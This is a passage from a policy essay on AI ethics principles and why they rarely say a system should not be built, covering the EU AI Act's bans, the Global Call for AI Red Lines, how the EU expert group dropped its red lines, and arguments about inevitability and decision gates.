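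Unlike the act's other bans, the ban on live identification applies only to use. If the invented city were in the EU, its police could not routinely compare everyone in the street with a general list of suspects, but they could search for a kidnapped child with permission from a court or an independent authority. The supplier could build the software and sell it to them, subject to the act's other requirements. The act would therefore restrict how the police use the system on most days, as the resident who objected to the cameras would want, but it would not stop the city from having it.

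Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the strongest exclusion list among these texts because it is precise and carries heavy fines. But it limits building less than Google's voluntary 2018 list did, since that list covered design as well as deployment. Article 5 is harder to remove, because the EU would need new legislation, whereas Google removed its list in a day.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

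On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners asked governments for an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced the appeal. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it.

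About 200 people had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, as eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reported. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have now signed, according to its website. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, are among the signatories who work for companies that any agreement would restrict, but their employers have not signed.

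The call's organisers leave it to scientists and diplomats to specify the red lines, which presumably made it easier to collect signatures from people who would disagree about the details. They offer ten examples, most of which concern use, deployment or release, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or impersonate people. Only two would forbid development. One covers systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, and the other covers systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

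The organisers adapted the shutdown example from the Universal Guidelines. The 2018 text obliges an institution to terminate a system once human control is no longer possible, but that may be too late, because a system that people no longer control may be hard to terminate. The new version would stop anyone from building a system that people could not shut down after something had gone wrong. It would also be much harder to apply, since inspectors would have to judge this before the system was built.

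No government appears to have formally answered the call, and no agreement of the kind sought was in place by early December 2026. The organisers report discussions with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in the first six months. Their account of events since the launch also cites support for binding guardrails from several leaders, but one of them, Pope Francis, died five months before the launch. Their example of the United States and China is better supported. The two countries' presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though that agreement covers only one use of AI and predates the call.

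UN officials have been sympathetic to the general idea. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported in September that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted common safety limits and independent verification. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to create such a framework within a year, which is almost a year past the campaign's deadline. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and the safeguards needed for their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Safeguards mostly concern how to build a system rather than whether to build it. The exception was autonomous weapons, where he again called for negotiations on a binding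 treaty.

Guterres made the November appeal at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants wanted help for poorer countries in getting computing power and an initiative to keep advanced AI under human control. These aims are compatible, but governments that feel shut out of AI have reason to be wary of agreements that ban building certain systems.

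The United States, home to several of the leading developers, opposes international control of AI. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He was not replying to the Global Call, but his position makes an agreement with robust enforcement hard to imagine.

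## Drafting by committee and the role of industry authors

In 2018 two members of an EU expert group on AI drew up a list of uses that Europe should rule out. The ethics guidelines that the group published in April 2019 omitted the list. Members who had wanted it blamed the companies in the group. But the group had 52 members and worked by consensus, so it might have dropped the list even without any companies.

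### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI and policy recommendations for governments. Two members had the job of defining red lines for the guidelines: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, reports that the two men held several workshops. Their list of red lines included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI that operates in disguise. The entry on weapons would have stopped work at the research stage.

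The list of excluded uses got as far as an early draft, which leaked. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, describes a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", with examples of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The heading had changed by 18 December 2018, when the group published a draft for consultation.

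| Version | Heading or place of the passage | What it says about the uses | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, 2018 | "Red Lines for the application of AI" | They "should not happen on EU-territory" | Exclusion list |
| Published draft, December 2018 | "Critical concerns raised by AI" | Members disagree about how far they raise concerns | Mention |
| Final guidelines, April 2019 | A last section that also gives examples of beneficial AI | They need careful consideration | Mention |

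The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) opens its section on critical concerns by admitting that members "did not reach agreement" about it. The section says that "due care should be given to what should not be done with AI", but most of what follows explains how to make the uses that raised concern acceptable. For instance, it says public authorities that score citizens in one limited area should publish their method and ideally let people opt out. On identification, it calls for better ways to obtain consent and says that identifying people can be desirable in cases of fraud and terrorist financing.

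The oddest passage, on autonomous weapons, could have appealed to both their opponents and their supporters. The group warned of an uncontrollable arms race and backed the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position, but it also noted that the weapons could reduce civilian harm, "e.g. saving selectively children".

The public consultation drew more than 500 comments, and they conflicted. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, objected to the draft's negative tone and did not want the guidelines to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, a reply from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and several academics, with Loi as main author, called the passage on scoring "entirely unclear". It asked whether a right to opt out of being scored would let spammers opt out of the scoring that spam filters rely on. The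 question is fair, and a group that wanted to ban scoring would have had to answer it, while a group that only wanted to express concern could leave it unanswered.

According to Klöver and Fanta, neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Metzinger overstated the change when he complained to them that the text no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) quotes a passage, which the group added after the consultation, under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and nobody may trade them off. If no acceptable trade-off exists, a system should not go ahead "in that form". The December draft had only told people to communicate and document their trade-offs, so the final text is firmer on this point.

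The guidelines no longer name any product to which the absolute rights apply. Metzinger (2019), in slides from March of that year, accepted that situations without an acceptable trade-off could arise, but saw "no real normative substance" in the concrete recommendations. A company that sells face recognition can sincerely endorse human dignity and keep selling the technology, but it would have found the leaked list harder to endorse.

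### Who sat on the group

Metzinger's slides divide the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in the whole group. Klöver and Fanta count 26 from industry, or half, by including the lobby associations. Loi counts 24 from business, 17 academics, 5 from civil society and 6 others. Access Now, a digital rights group that was represented in the group, complains in *Laying down the law on AI* of a "majority of business representatives", which none of these counts supports. Industry did have the most members in every count, and the software company SAP was connected to the group through an employee, its trade association and the chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

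Metzinger says that the industry members pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gives a similar account. She says that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, played down the risks of AI and made sure that the term was removed. DigitalEurope is a Brussels lobby association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

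DigitalEurope declined to comment when Klöver and Fanta asked about this. Its public statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), praises the group's diversity and its efforts to find consensus, and asks for "concrete and pragmatic guidance" for companies and governments, but does not mention red lines. Metzinger and Pachl had both wanted a tougher document, so their accounts should be treated with some care, but they worked for different organisations and agree on who pushed to have the red lines removed. The leaked heading confirms that the red lines existed and disappeared, but not who removed them.

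Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the process more favourably. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and she infers that no camp could impose its views on the others. That is true, but the same rules also let any camp block a clause. A member who wanted the red lines out only had to keep objecting, while Metzinger and Bergmann had to persuade everyone else.

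Members could also refuse to sign and publish a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Metzinger later described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud", though in the same article, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them the best in the world on the subject. He presumably thought that signing a weak text was better than dissenting, and others who wanted red lines may have reasoned the same way.

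### The academics' own dispute

The fiercest argument in the group was about long-term risks, and academics led both sides of it. The December draft gave three examples of possible developments: AI with subjective experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and AI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The drafters granted that these might be very unlikely, but thought they could be very harmful. They warned in a footnote that artificial consciousness might create large amounts of suffering in the machines themselves.

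Metzinger wanted to keep this material. The AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. Smuha recalls that members were still debating it in the last hour of the last meeting. The examples ended up in a footnote, which records that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) writes that he helped Metzinger prepare some text towards the end, but none of it survived.

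People outside industry also opposed this section. AlgorithmWatch and the academics who wrote with Loi argued that including hypothetical harms without scientific evidence would weaken the document's "overall respectability". Some company members may have been glad to see the section go, but two academics were prepared to walk out, which was probably enough to get it removed.

Smuha writes that disagreements on the most controversial points often did not follow the camps, and gives as examples artificial general intelligence and whether to include a principle of doing good. She does not say this of the red lines, so her remark has little bearing on Metzinger's and Pachl's version of that dispute.

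### Why vague clauses outlast refusals

A large group can drop clauses that rule out building a system without anyone planning it. Suppose all 52 members must accept a clause, and each accepts it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The clause then survives with probability *p*⁵².

| Invented clause | Chance that one member accepts it | Chance that all 52 do |
|---|---|---|
| "Governments must not score their citizens" | 0.98 | About 35% |
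| "AI should respect human dignity" | 0.999 | About 95% |

Each member in this example would accept 49 out of 50 clauses like the ban on scoring, yet the ban still fails about two times in three. Four specific bans, about as many as Metzinger and Bergmann's examples, would all survive only 1.5% of the time, compared with 81% for four vague clauses. In a group of only ten, the ban on scoring would pass 82% of the time.

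Real committees differ from this in several ways, some of which help a refusal:

- Members do not decide independently. Suppose the 23 company members act as a bloc. If the bloc is as agreeable as any single member, the ban's chances rise to about 55%, because there are fewer separate people to satisfy. If the bloc is as likely to object as to accept, they fall to about 28%.
- Members bargain. Someone who dislikes one clause may accept it in exchange for another.
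- Members rarely use a veto on a single sentence. The EU group reached consensus on the document as a whole, and its first page warns that not every member agrees with every statement.
- Drafters reword a clause that meets resistance, where the model would simply delete it.

The last difference probably matters most. A drafter who sees that three people won't sign a document containing "red lines" can try "critical concerns" instead and keep their signatures. The document then still covers the subject but no longer rules anything out.

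The model also leaves out the uses of vagueness. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) analyse the guidelines using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term kept vague so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. One of their examples is "sustainability", which appeals both to people who want green growth and to people who want less growth. They argue that "trustworthy AI" united lawyers, ethicists and industry in the same way, and that industry's demands came to dominate the coalition. On this view the Commission needed a vague term, whereas in the model vagueness is only what remains after everyone has objected.

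They treat ethics and industry as separate camps, as the guidelines do, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy. In the EU group, for example, an algorithm developer from an online retailer helped write the red lines, and two ethics scholars forced the removal of the long-term risks.

Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague". He may be right about some sentences, but vagueness in a text that 52 people signed is weak evidence that anyone intended it.

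### What the same group wrote in June

The group, which had the same mandate and still included many companies, published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute over red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation. Pachl had expected trouble.

The recommendations were nevertheless more restrictive than the guidelines. Smuha reports that the group called for exploring binding rules on the "critical concerns", along with mandatory traceability and oversight before deployment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The group also asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals with AI, one of the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had originally wanted to rule out.

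The June document was less vague than the April one, so neither the company members nor the consensus rule can have made refusals impossible. The two documents probably differed because they were written for different readers. The April guidelines were for organisations that develop and use AI, including the members' own employers, so a red line there would have been a promise by the signatories. A recommendation to legislators commits nobody until it becomes law, and the law would then bind competitors too. A company that doesn't score citizens also has little to lose from a law against scoring them.

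The Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the paper ignored autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 for talks on banning them. They wondered whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

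The group developed the guidelines' list of questions for checking a system against its requirements further than any other part. Bonefeld-Dahl had helped to lead the work on the list. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page, the group turned it into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers after a trial that ended in December 2019, and presented the checklist in July 2020. The red line on scoring returned separately from the guidelines, in Article 5 of the AI Act.

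### Ethics washing

Critics of industry's role in AI ethics often call it "ethics washing". Metzinger's slides define this as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The charge is about motive, so a company that publishes principles because it believes in them is not ethics washing, even if the principles are weak.

Rodrigo Ochigame made the best-known version of the charge in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, an article for The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, which has many corporate sponsors, and argued that technology companies had funded and promoted the field to avoid legal restrictions. The article distinguishes three outcomes for a controversial technology: voluntary principles with no new law, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Ochigame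 argued that companies can accept the first two and that most well-funded research on AI ethics stays within them.

This would explain why so much of the field is about how to build AI systems. A sponsor can influence what gets studied without telling anyone what to conclude, by paying for work on measuring bias but not for work on whether police should have face recognition at all. Klöver and Fanta mention a similar arrangement in Munich, where Facebook financed an institute for AI ethics. But the pattern also has a more innocent explanation, since bias is easier to measure and so easier to publish on. Ochigame's evidence comes largely from one laboratory and its partners, and it cannot show what the same researchers would have written with other funding.

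Smuha rejects the charge against the EU group. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so she thinks the members should not be blamed for producing them. They set up a small legal task force to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace law, and they stated that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation. The Commission had also asked the same people to advise on new laws, which would have made little sense if the aim was to avoid them.

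Part of the charge can be checked against the timetable. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, and that this suited DigitalEurope by giving companies more time. When the group published the December draft, it expected to deliver its policy recommendations in May 2019. It published them in late June, so the suspension delayed them by less than two months. The longer delay came afterwards. The Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission produced only a policy paper in that time, and the AI Act did not enter into force until 2024. Five years is long but not unusual for a major EU law, and nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the ethics debate.

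In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that companies use ethics as a shield, but objected to critics who dismiss ethics altogether. Whether to build a system is itself an ethical question, so someone who dismisses all AI ethics as public relations also discards the arguments for refusing to build it.

Metzinger's practice is closer to Bietti's reply than his language suggests. He described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy, but then asked for more of them, in universities and away from companies. He also argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy government that acquires robust and reliable AI will behave badly more effectively. This is a better objection to "trustworthy AI" than the term's vagueness. The resident who objected to the street cameras could have made the same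 argument about the engineers' repair.

### Documents with and without industry authors

One group's example cannot show how much industry authorship matters in general. In a 2021 study, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues compared 112 documents from public bodies, companies and non-governmental organisations. As the critics would expect, company documents covered fewer ethical topics, engaged less with law and regulation, and had fewer people involved in writing them. But a document can cover every ethical topic researchers look for and still assume that somebody will build the system.

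Companies also accept some kinds of refusal. BSA, a software industry trade group, commented on the first draft of a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft gave executives ultimate responsibility for decisions about developing and deploying AI. BSA asked NIST to be more specific and state that executives should have a role in "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems. In BSA's own framework, staff brief executives for that decision while the project is still an idea, before anyone has acquired data.

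BSA's proposal specifies what triggers a decision, who makes it and when, which is early enough to keep a company from building something it should not. This is closer to a decision gate than what most governments' principles contain. But the proposal has no criteria for refusing a project, so the deciders, who are executives of the company that hopes to sell the product, could approve nearly anything. BSA also suggested that NIST's risk assessment should consider "impacts" instead of "risk and harms", so that benefits would count as well, which would make approval easier to justify.

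So the trade group accepted that a company might say no, as long as it decided case by case. A red line written by an outside committee would take that decision away from the company. The disagreement in Brussels may have had the same cause, but DigitalEurope's silence means we can't be sure.

The evidence that industry authors are the main reason for the silence on whether to build is mixed. If they were, documents written without them should contain refusals much more often. The Universal Guidelines, from civil society groups, fit this prediction. But five of the seven sets of military principles are silent, although companies issued none of them, and so are the principles of the OECD and Japan. Google wrote its 2018 principles by itself and included an exclusion list, under pressure from its staff. The Montréal Declaration, which industry practitioners helped to write, also has an exclusion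 list.

A better, broader version of the explanation is that authors tend to leave out refusals that would go against their own interests. This covers both companies with products to sell and defence ministries with weapons to buy. It predicts that authors without industry ties will readily refuse other people's projects but rarely their own, and that any author who does give something up will usually have done so under pressure.

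If the need for consensus also weakens refusals, they should become rarer or vaguer as more signatories have to agree, whoever they are. UNESCO's recommendation, which 193 states adopted, names mass surveillance but leaves it undefined. To separate the effect of consensus from the effect of who writes the document, researchers would have to compare documents with similar authors and different rules for agreeing on the text. They could study a committee of companies that decided by majority vote, or a large coalition of campaigners that needed every member's signature.

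## Mandates, and the assumption that AI will be built anyway

Governments often commission AI principles as part of a plan to adopt AI. By the time the drafters meet, someone else has already decided to build, and the drafters' job is to work out how. In such cases, it may not matter much whether the drafters come from industry.

### What the drafters had to produce

The instructions behind four of these documents are public. The EU expert group's instructions appear in the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, from March 2018. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), a committee that advises the US defence department, described its task in the proposal that led to the department's 2020 principles. Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI printed its founding decision as an appendix to its principles. The Government of India summarised its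 drafting committee's instructions in February 2026.

| Drafters | What they had to produce | The plan behind it |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Ethics guidelines on fairness, safety, transparency, work, democracy and fundamental rights | "to support the implementation of the European initiative on AI" |
| US Defense Innovation Board | Principles "for the design, development, and deployment of AI", in combat and elsewhere | A strategy of using AI to "transform all functions of the Department positively" |
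| Japanese council | "basic principles for implementing and sharing AI in a better way" | A national AI strategy that would reflect the principles |
| Indian committee | "suitable governance guidelines", drawing on existing laws, global developments, published work and public feedback | A national programme with a "deployment-first philosophy" |

None of the four bodies was asked to consider whether to build anything. The European Commission invited experts to join a group supporting an initiative that it had not yet published but promised "in the coming months". The Commission acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about AI, but wrote that they should be addressed "to build trust and raise awareness". That helps people who would accept a system once they trusted it, but does little for the resident who objected to the street cameras without ever doubting that the software worked.

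Over 15 months, the Defense Innovation Board took advice from more than 100 experts, held round tables that included human rights lawyers and arms control activists, and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It thought other organisations' principles had raised more questions than they answered "about the limits of how AI might be used".

Yet the board did not name anything that the department should refuse to build. It recommended "greater precaution and scrutiny" for immature or dangerous applications, and said it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". It held that AI "is and will be an essential capability". According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the defence strategy that the board was serving supports AI "as a warfighting tool". Opponents of military AI could speak to the board, but its mandate did not include recommending what they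 wanted.

Japan's council came closer to asking whether a system should be built. It wrote that people still have to decide "What are we using AI for?", and it warned against using AI to control behaviour. But its goal was an "AI-Ready Society", in which companies base their strategies on using AI and the government removes rules that get in the way. The council also had little time. The government founded it on 15 February 2019 and the principles were ready in March, according to Global NAPs' *Japan*, though the council could build on an earlier council's discussions.

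The Indian instructions fit the explanation less well. Going by the government's summary of them, the committee was free to rank restraint above innovation, but it ranked innovation above restraint. The wider policy may have influenced the members without being part of their instructions, or they may simply have agreed with it.

The European mandate also did not forbid the group from saying that a system should not be built. It covered dignity and fundamental rights, which was broad enough for two members to draft red lines. The group was separately asked to advise on legislation, which allowed it to recommend a ban in June 2019.

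If mandates matter more than industry authorship, we would expect officials who write principles as part of an adoption plan to be as silent as any company on whether a system should be built. We would also expect people from industry who work without such a plan to be more willing to say that some systems should not be built. The US and Japanese principles are poor tests of this because people from industry helped write both. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the US board (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*), and Japan's council had members from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and a Sony laboratory.

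NATO is a clearer case. Its member governments agreed its principles as part of an AI strategy, and the principles don't address whether a system should be built. Industry practitioners helped write the Montréal Declaration, but it was not part of a government plan to adopt AI, and it has an exclusion list. So does the opinion of France's defence ethics committee, whose job was to give ethical advice rather than carry out an AI strategy. These are only a few cases, but they favour the mandate as the explanation.

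### Inevitability and rivalry

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found the same arguments for why a country must adopt AI in all four. The governments describe AI as a revolution that is already under way. They argue that other countries are racing to lead it, so a country that holds back will lose its prosperity or its security. They also argue that the nation needs strong leadership because the outcome is uncertain.

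The rivalry is often explicit. A German strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The US defence department wrote that failing to adopt AI would leave it with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Chatham House, a London think tank, has asked whether ethical principles can be reconciled with "the precepts of AI supremacy". A country that believes it must win will find it hard to keep a principle that might require it to stop competing in some areas of AI.

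Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the call for leadership is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is an unstoppable force, since leaders can't do much about such a force. In practice, the strategies let leaders choose what kind of AI their country will have, from German manufacturing to Chinese systems for maintaining social order, but not whether to have it. Predicting that AI is inevitable may also help to make it so. Once a government has promised an AI future and paid for part of it, officials would lose face by stopping, so an option becomes a requirement. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the legal scholar Julia Powles, who complained that the aim is always to fix AI systems, "never to use a different system or no system at all".

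National AI strategies are partly promotional, though, so it would be surprising for one to recommend against using AI. The comparison shows how governments justify adopting AI, but it doesn't show that this reasoning is why any set of principles omits the option of not building a system.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found the same assumption among lawmakers. The study covers 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers.

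Blumenthal was right that no pause would happen. But he chaired the responsible subcommittee, and legislators can change the lack of rules he described. He had also heard from two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who thought a pause was possible, since they had signed an open letter asking for one. Leach picked representative quotations and did not count them, so the study can't show how many senators agreed with Blumenthal.

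People can also think AI is enormously important without thinking it is inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it built faster; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms. The paper concludes that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined, but its own evidence fits this conclusion poorly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development, which would make no sense if governments couldn't do so, and the Distributed AI Research Institute regards refusing a harmful system as a valid choice.

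### The argument and its premises

As a reason not to refuse a project, inevitability depends on four premises:

1. If we don't build the system, somebody else will.
2. Their system will do at least as much harm as ours would have done.
3. Refusing will cost us money, security or influence.
4. The only good reason to refuse is to prevent the harm.

A single organisation can often stop a particular system, even though it cannot stop AI in general. People who argue that somebody else will build it anyway often confuse the two. Companies will certainly go on making face recognition, but if the invented city turns down its camera project, no rival will come and run one on its streets. Much the same is true of a hospital or a welfare office.

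Even when a competitor is ready to build a system, the argument that it will be built anyway requires near certainty. Suppose a system would earn its maker $2 million and do $100 million of harm, and there is a 90% chance that a competitor would otherwise build an equally harmful one. Refusing to build it still prevents $10 million of harm on average, five times the lost profit. The expected harm prevented would be less than the profit only if that chance were above 98%. People who call a technology inevitable rarely have evidence for a probability that high.

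People who call a technology inevitable have been confidently wrong before. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf reviews issues of *Wired* magazine from the following years and finds writers insisting that these restrictions would fail. The physicist Richard Seed wrote in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A February 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within 12 months, and the head of a biotechnology company told its author that the procedure was "too bloody easy". The company closed in 2003, and there is still no confirmed human clone.

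Karpf credits dull institutions with preventing human cloning. A rogue university team would have needed money, equipment and colleagues, and would have had to deceive a review board and risk its members' careers. That is plausible, but cloning was also very difficult (Dolly took 277 tries), and few people wanted a copy of themselves. The case shows that a claim of inevitability can be false, but it is weaker evidence that restraint was the reason.

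The comparison with AI also fails because the two are funded differently. Karpf argues that private investors avoid basic research that may never lead to a product, so governments could hold cloning back by not funding the research. AI companies pay for enormous amounts of research themselves and sell products along the way.

Blinding laser weapons are closer to the military case, because rival armies could have used them. A Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one in 1995, when governments agreed to ban them under the same UN convention whose members have since failed to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such lasers have stayed out of ordinary use in war, but the ban covers only using and transferring them and doesn't mention developing them. Armies also gave up fairly little by accepting it, since they kept their laser rangefinders and had plenty of other ways to stop an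 enemy soldier. Autonomy in weapons is much more useful to them, and it is harder to inspect, since a software update might remove the human operator from a drone without changing its appearance.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of other technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because failed arms treaties are remembered better than weapons that were never built. This is a fair point, but his list doesn't show how many other technologies went ahead. Maas also accepts that cost, infighting or doubts about feasibility explain some cases.

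One entry on the list, nuclear weapons, bears on whether refusing to build a system is pointless if a rival builds one. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Every government that stopped could have correctly said that others would build the weapons anyway. Nine countries have them today, and the world would probably be more dangerous if thirty did.

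Maas thinks that projects were easier to drop when one institution controlled them, they needed many years of work and they earned nothing along the way, and that public dislike also helped. AI as a whole lacks several of these features, since it has many owners and makes money at almost every stage. A particular application can be much more like those older projects. For example, a city's camera network has one owner, and residents may well dislike it.

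The consequences of refusing vary just as much. An army that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war, but the city that refuses the cameras loses nothing if the next city installs them. Some people refuse because they don't want to take part, whatever happens elsewhere. A surgeon who won't perform lobotomies, for example, need not change her mind because a colleague is willing to perform them.

If rivalry explains the silence better than industry authorship does, armies and leading AI companies should be about equally silent on whether a system should be built, while hospitals and city councils should raise the question even when their committees include people from industry. Google's reasons for revising its principles in 2025 fit this prediction because they included global competition. The British and French positions on fully autonomous weapons don't fit it, since both countries have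 rivals that might build them. A researcher could test the prediction more directly by grading the AI principles of hospitals and city councils on whether they raise the question.

### The case for leaving the question to others

Some drafters may have left the question out deliberately, and they may have been right. On this view, AI principles are like a building code, which sets the same rules for walls, wiring and fire exits in a school as in a casino. The code isn't expected to consider whether the town needs a casino, because a planning committee decides that. Similarly, the legislature would decide whether an AI system should be built.

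People who write general principles don't know which systems the principles will apply to. The same text may have to cover a spam filter, a program that reads X-rays and a missile, and a rule strict enough for the missile would be far too strict for the filter. India's government says it designed its principles to be technology-neutral and to work across sectors, which makes it hard to name products that nobody should build. Christina Montgomery of IBM made a related argument at the Senate hearings when she asked for rules on "specific use cases, not regulating the technology itself".

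Bans also restrict other people, who should have some say in them. Nobody elected the EU expert group or the Defense Innovation Board. The Commission said in advance that the group's work would not bind it, and the board wrote that the Defense Department alone would decide what to do with its advice. A legislature can take evidence from everyone affected and bind all competitors at once, and voters can remove its members if they get it wrong. In Europe, having experts advise and lawmakers decide worked more or less as intended. The expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring, and lawmakers later enacted a narrower ban on social scoring. The Commission calls the group's work central to its approach to AI.

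A casino's owner needs planning permission before the building code matters, but a company can usually build an AI system without asking anyone. If drafters leave the question of whether to build a system to legislators, and legislators believe, as Blumenthal did, that nobody will stop building AI, then neither group addresses it. Legislatures also decide only what to forbid to everyone, and many bad projects are legal. If a hospital chatbot would give worse advice than the nurse it replaces, somebody at the hospital has to reject it.

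The defence also justifies omitting exclusion lists much better than it justifies omitting decision gates. Drafters who know nothing about a future system can still require somebody to consider whether to build it. For instance, they could require a named official who does not stand to gain from a project to record why it should go ahead before it receives any money, and let that official refuse it. That rule names no product and bans nothing, so it takes no decision away from elected bodies. The team with the spam filter would need perhaps ten minutes to comply. Officials might eventually paste the same paragraph into every file, but the drafters could address this by adding criteria. UNESCO's test of proportionality and scientific basis shows that criteria can be general and still exclude something.

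If drafters are silent because they think the question belongs elsewhere, they should answer it when they write about a single application. If they are silent because industry wrote the documents, companies should stay silent there too, at least about products they sell. The UK Ministry of Defence fits the first explanation, since it only mentions the question in its general principles but includes a refusal in its annex on autonomous weapons. The US defence department fits it less well, because even its directive on autonomous weapons rules none of them out. Google's 2018 principles and the Universal Guidelines also fit it poorly, because both are general texts with exclusion lists. Documents about single applications would be the best evidence, but the surveys by Hagendorff and by Fjeld's team left them out.

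## Frameworks with a point at which a project can be refused

A few civilian frameworks include a step in which an organisation decides whether an AI system should exist, much as armed forces do in weapons reviews. Whether that step could stop a bad project depends on what triggers the decision, when it is made, what criteria apply, who decides, and what happens if the answer is no.

Suppose the city with the street cameras now wants software that scores welfare claimants for their risk of fraud. The city pays benefits to 50,000 people, and 1% of them, or 500, are cheating. The software catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. It would flag 400 guilty people and 2,475 innocent ones, so 86% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

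*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes MiDAS, a fraud detection system at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. The agency used it for over two years before discovering that more than 90% of the cases it flagged were false.

### NIST's go/no-go decision

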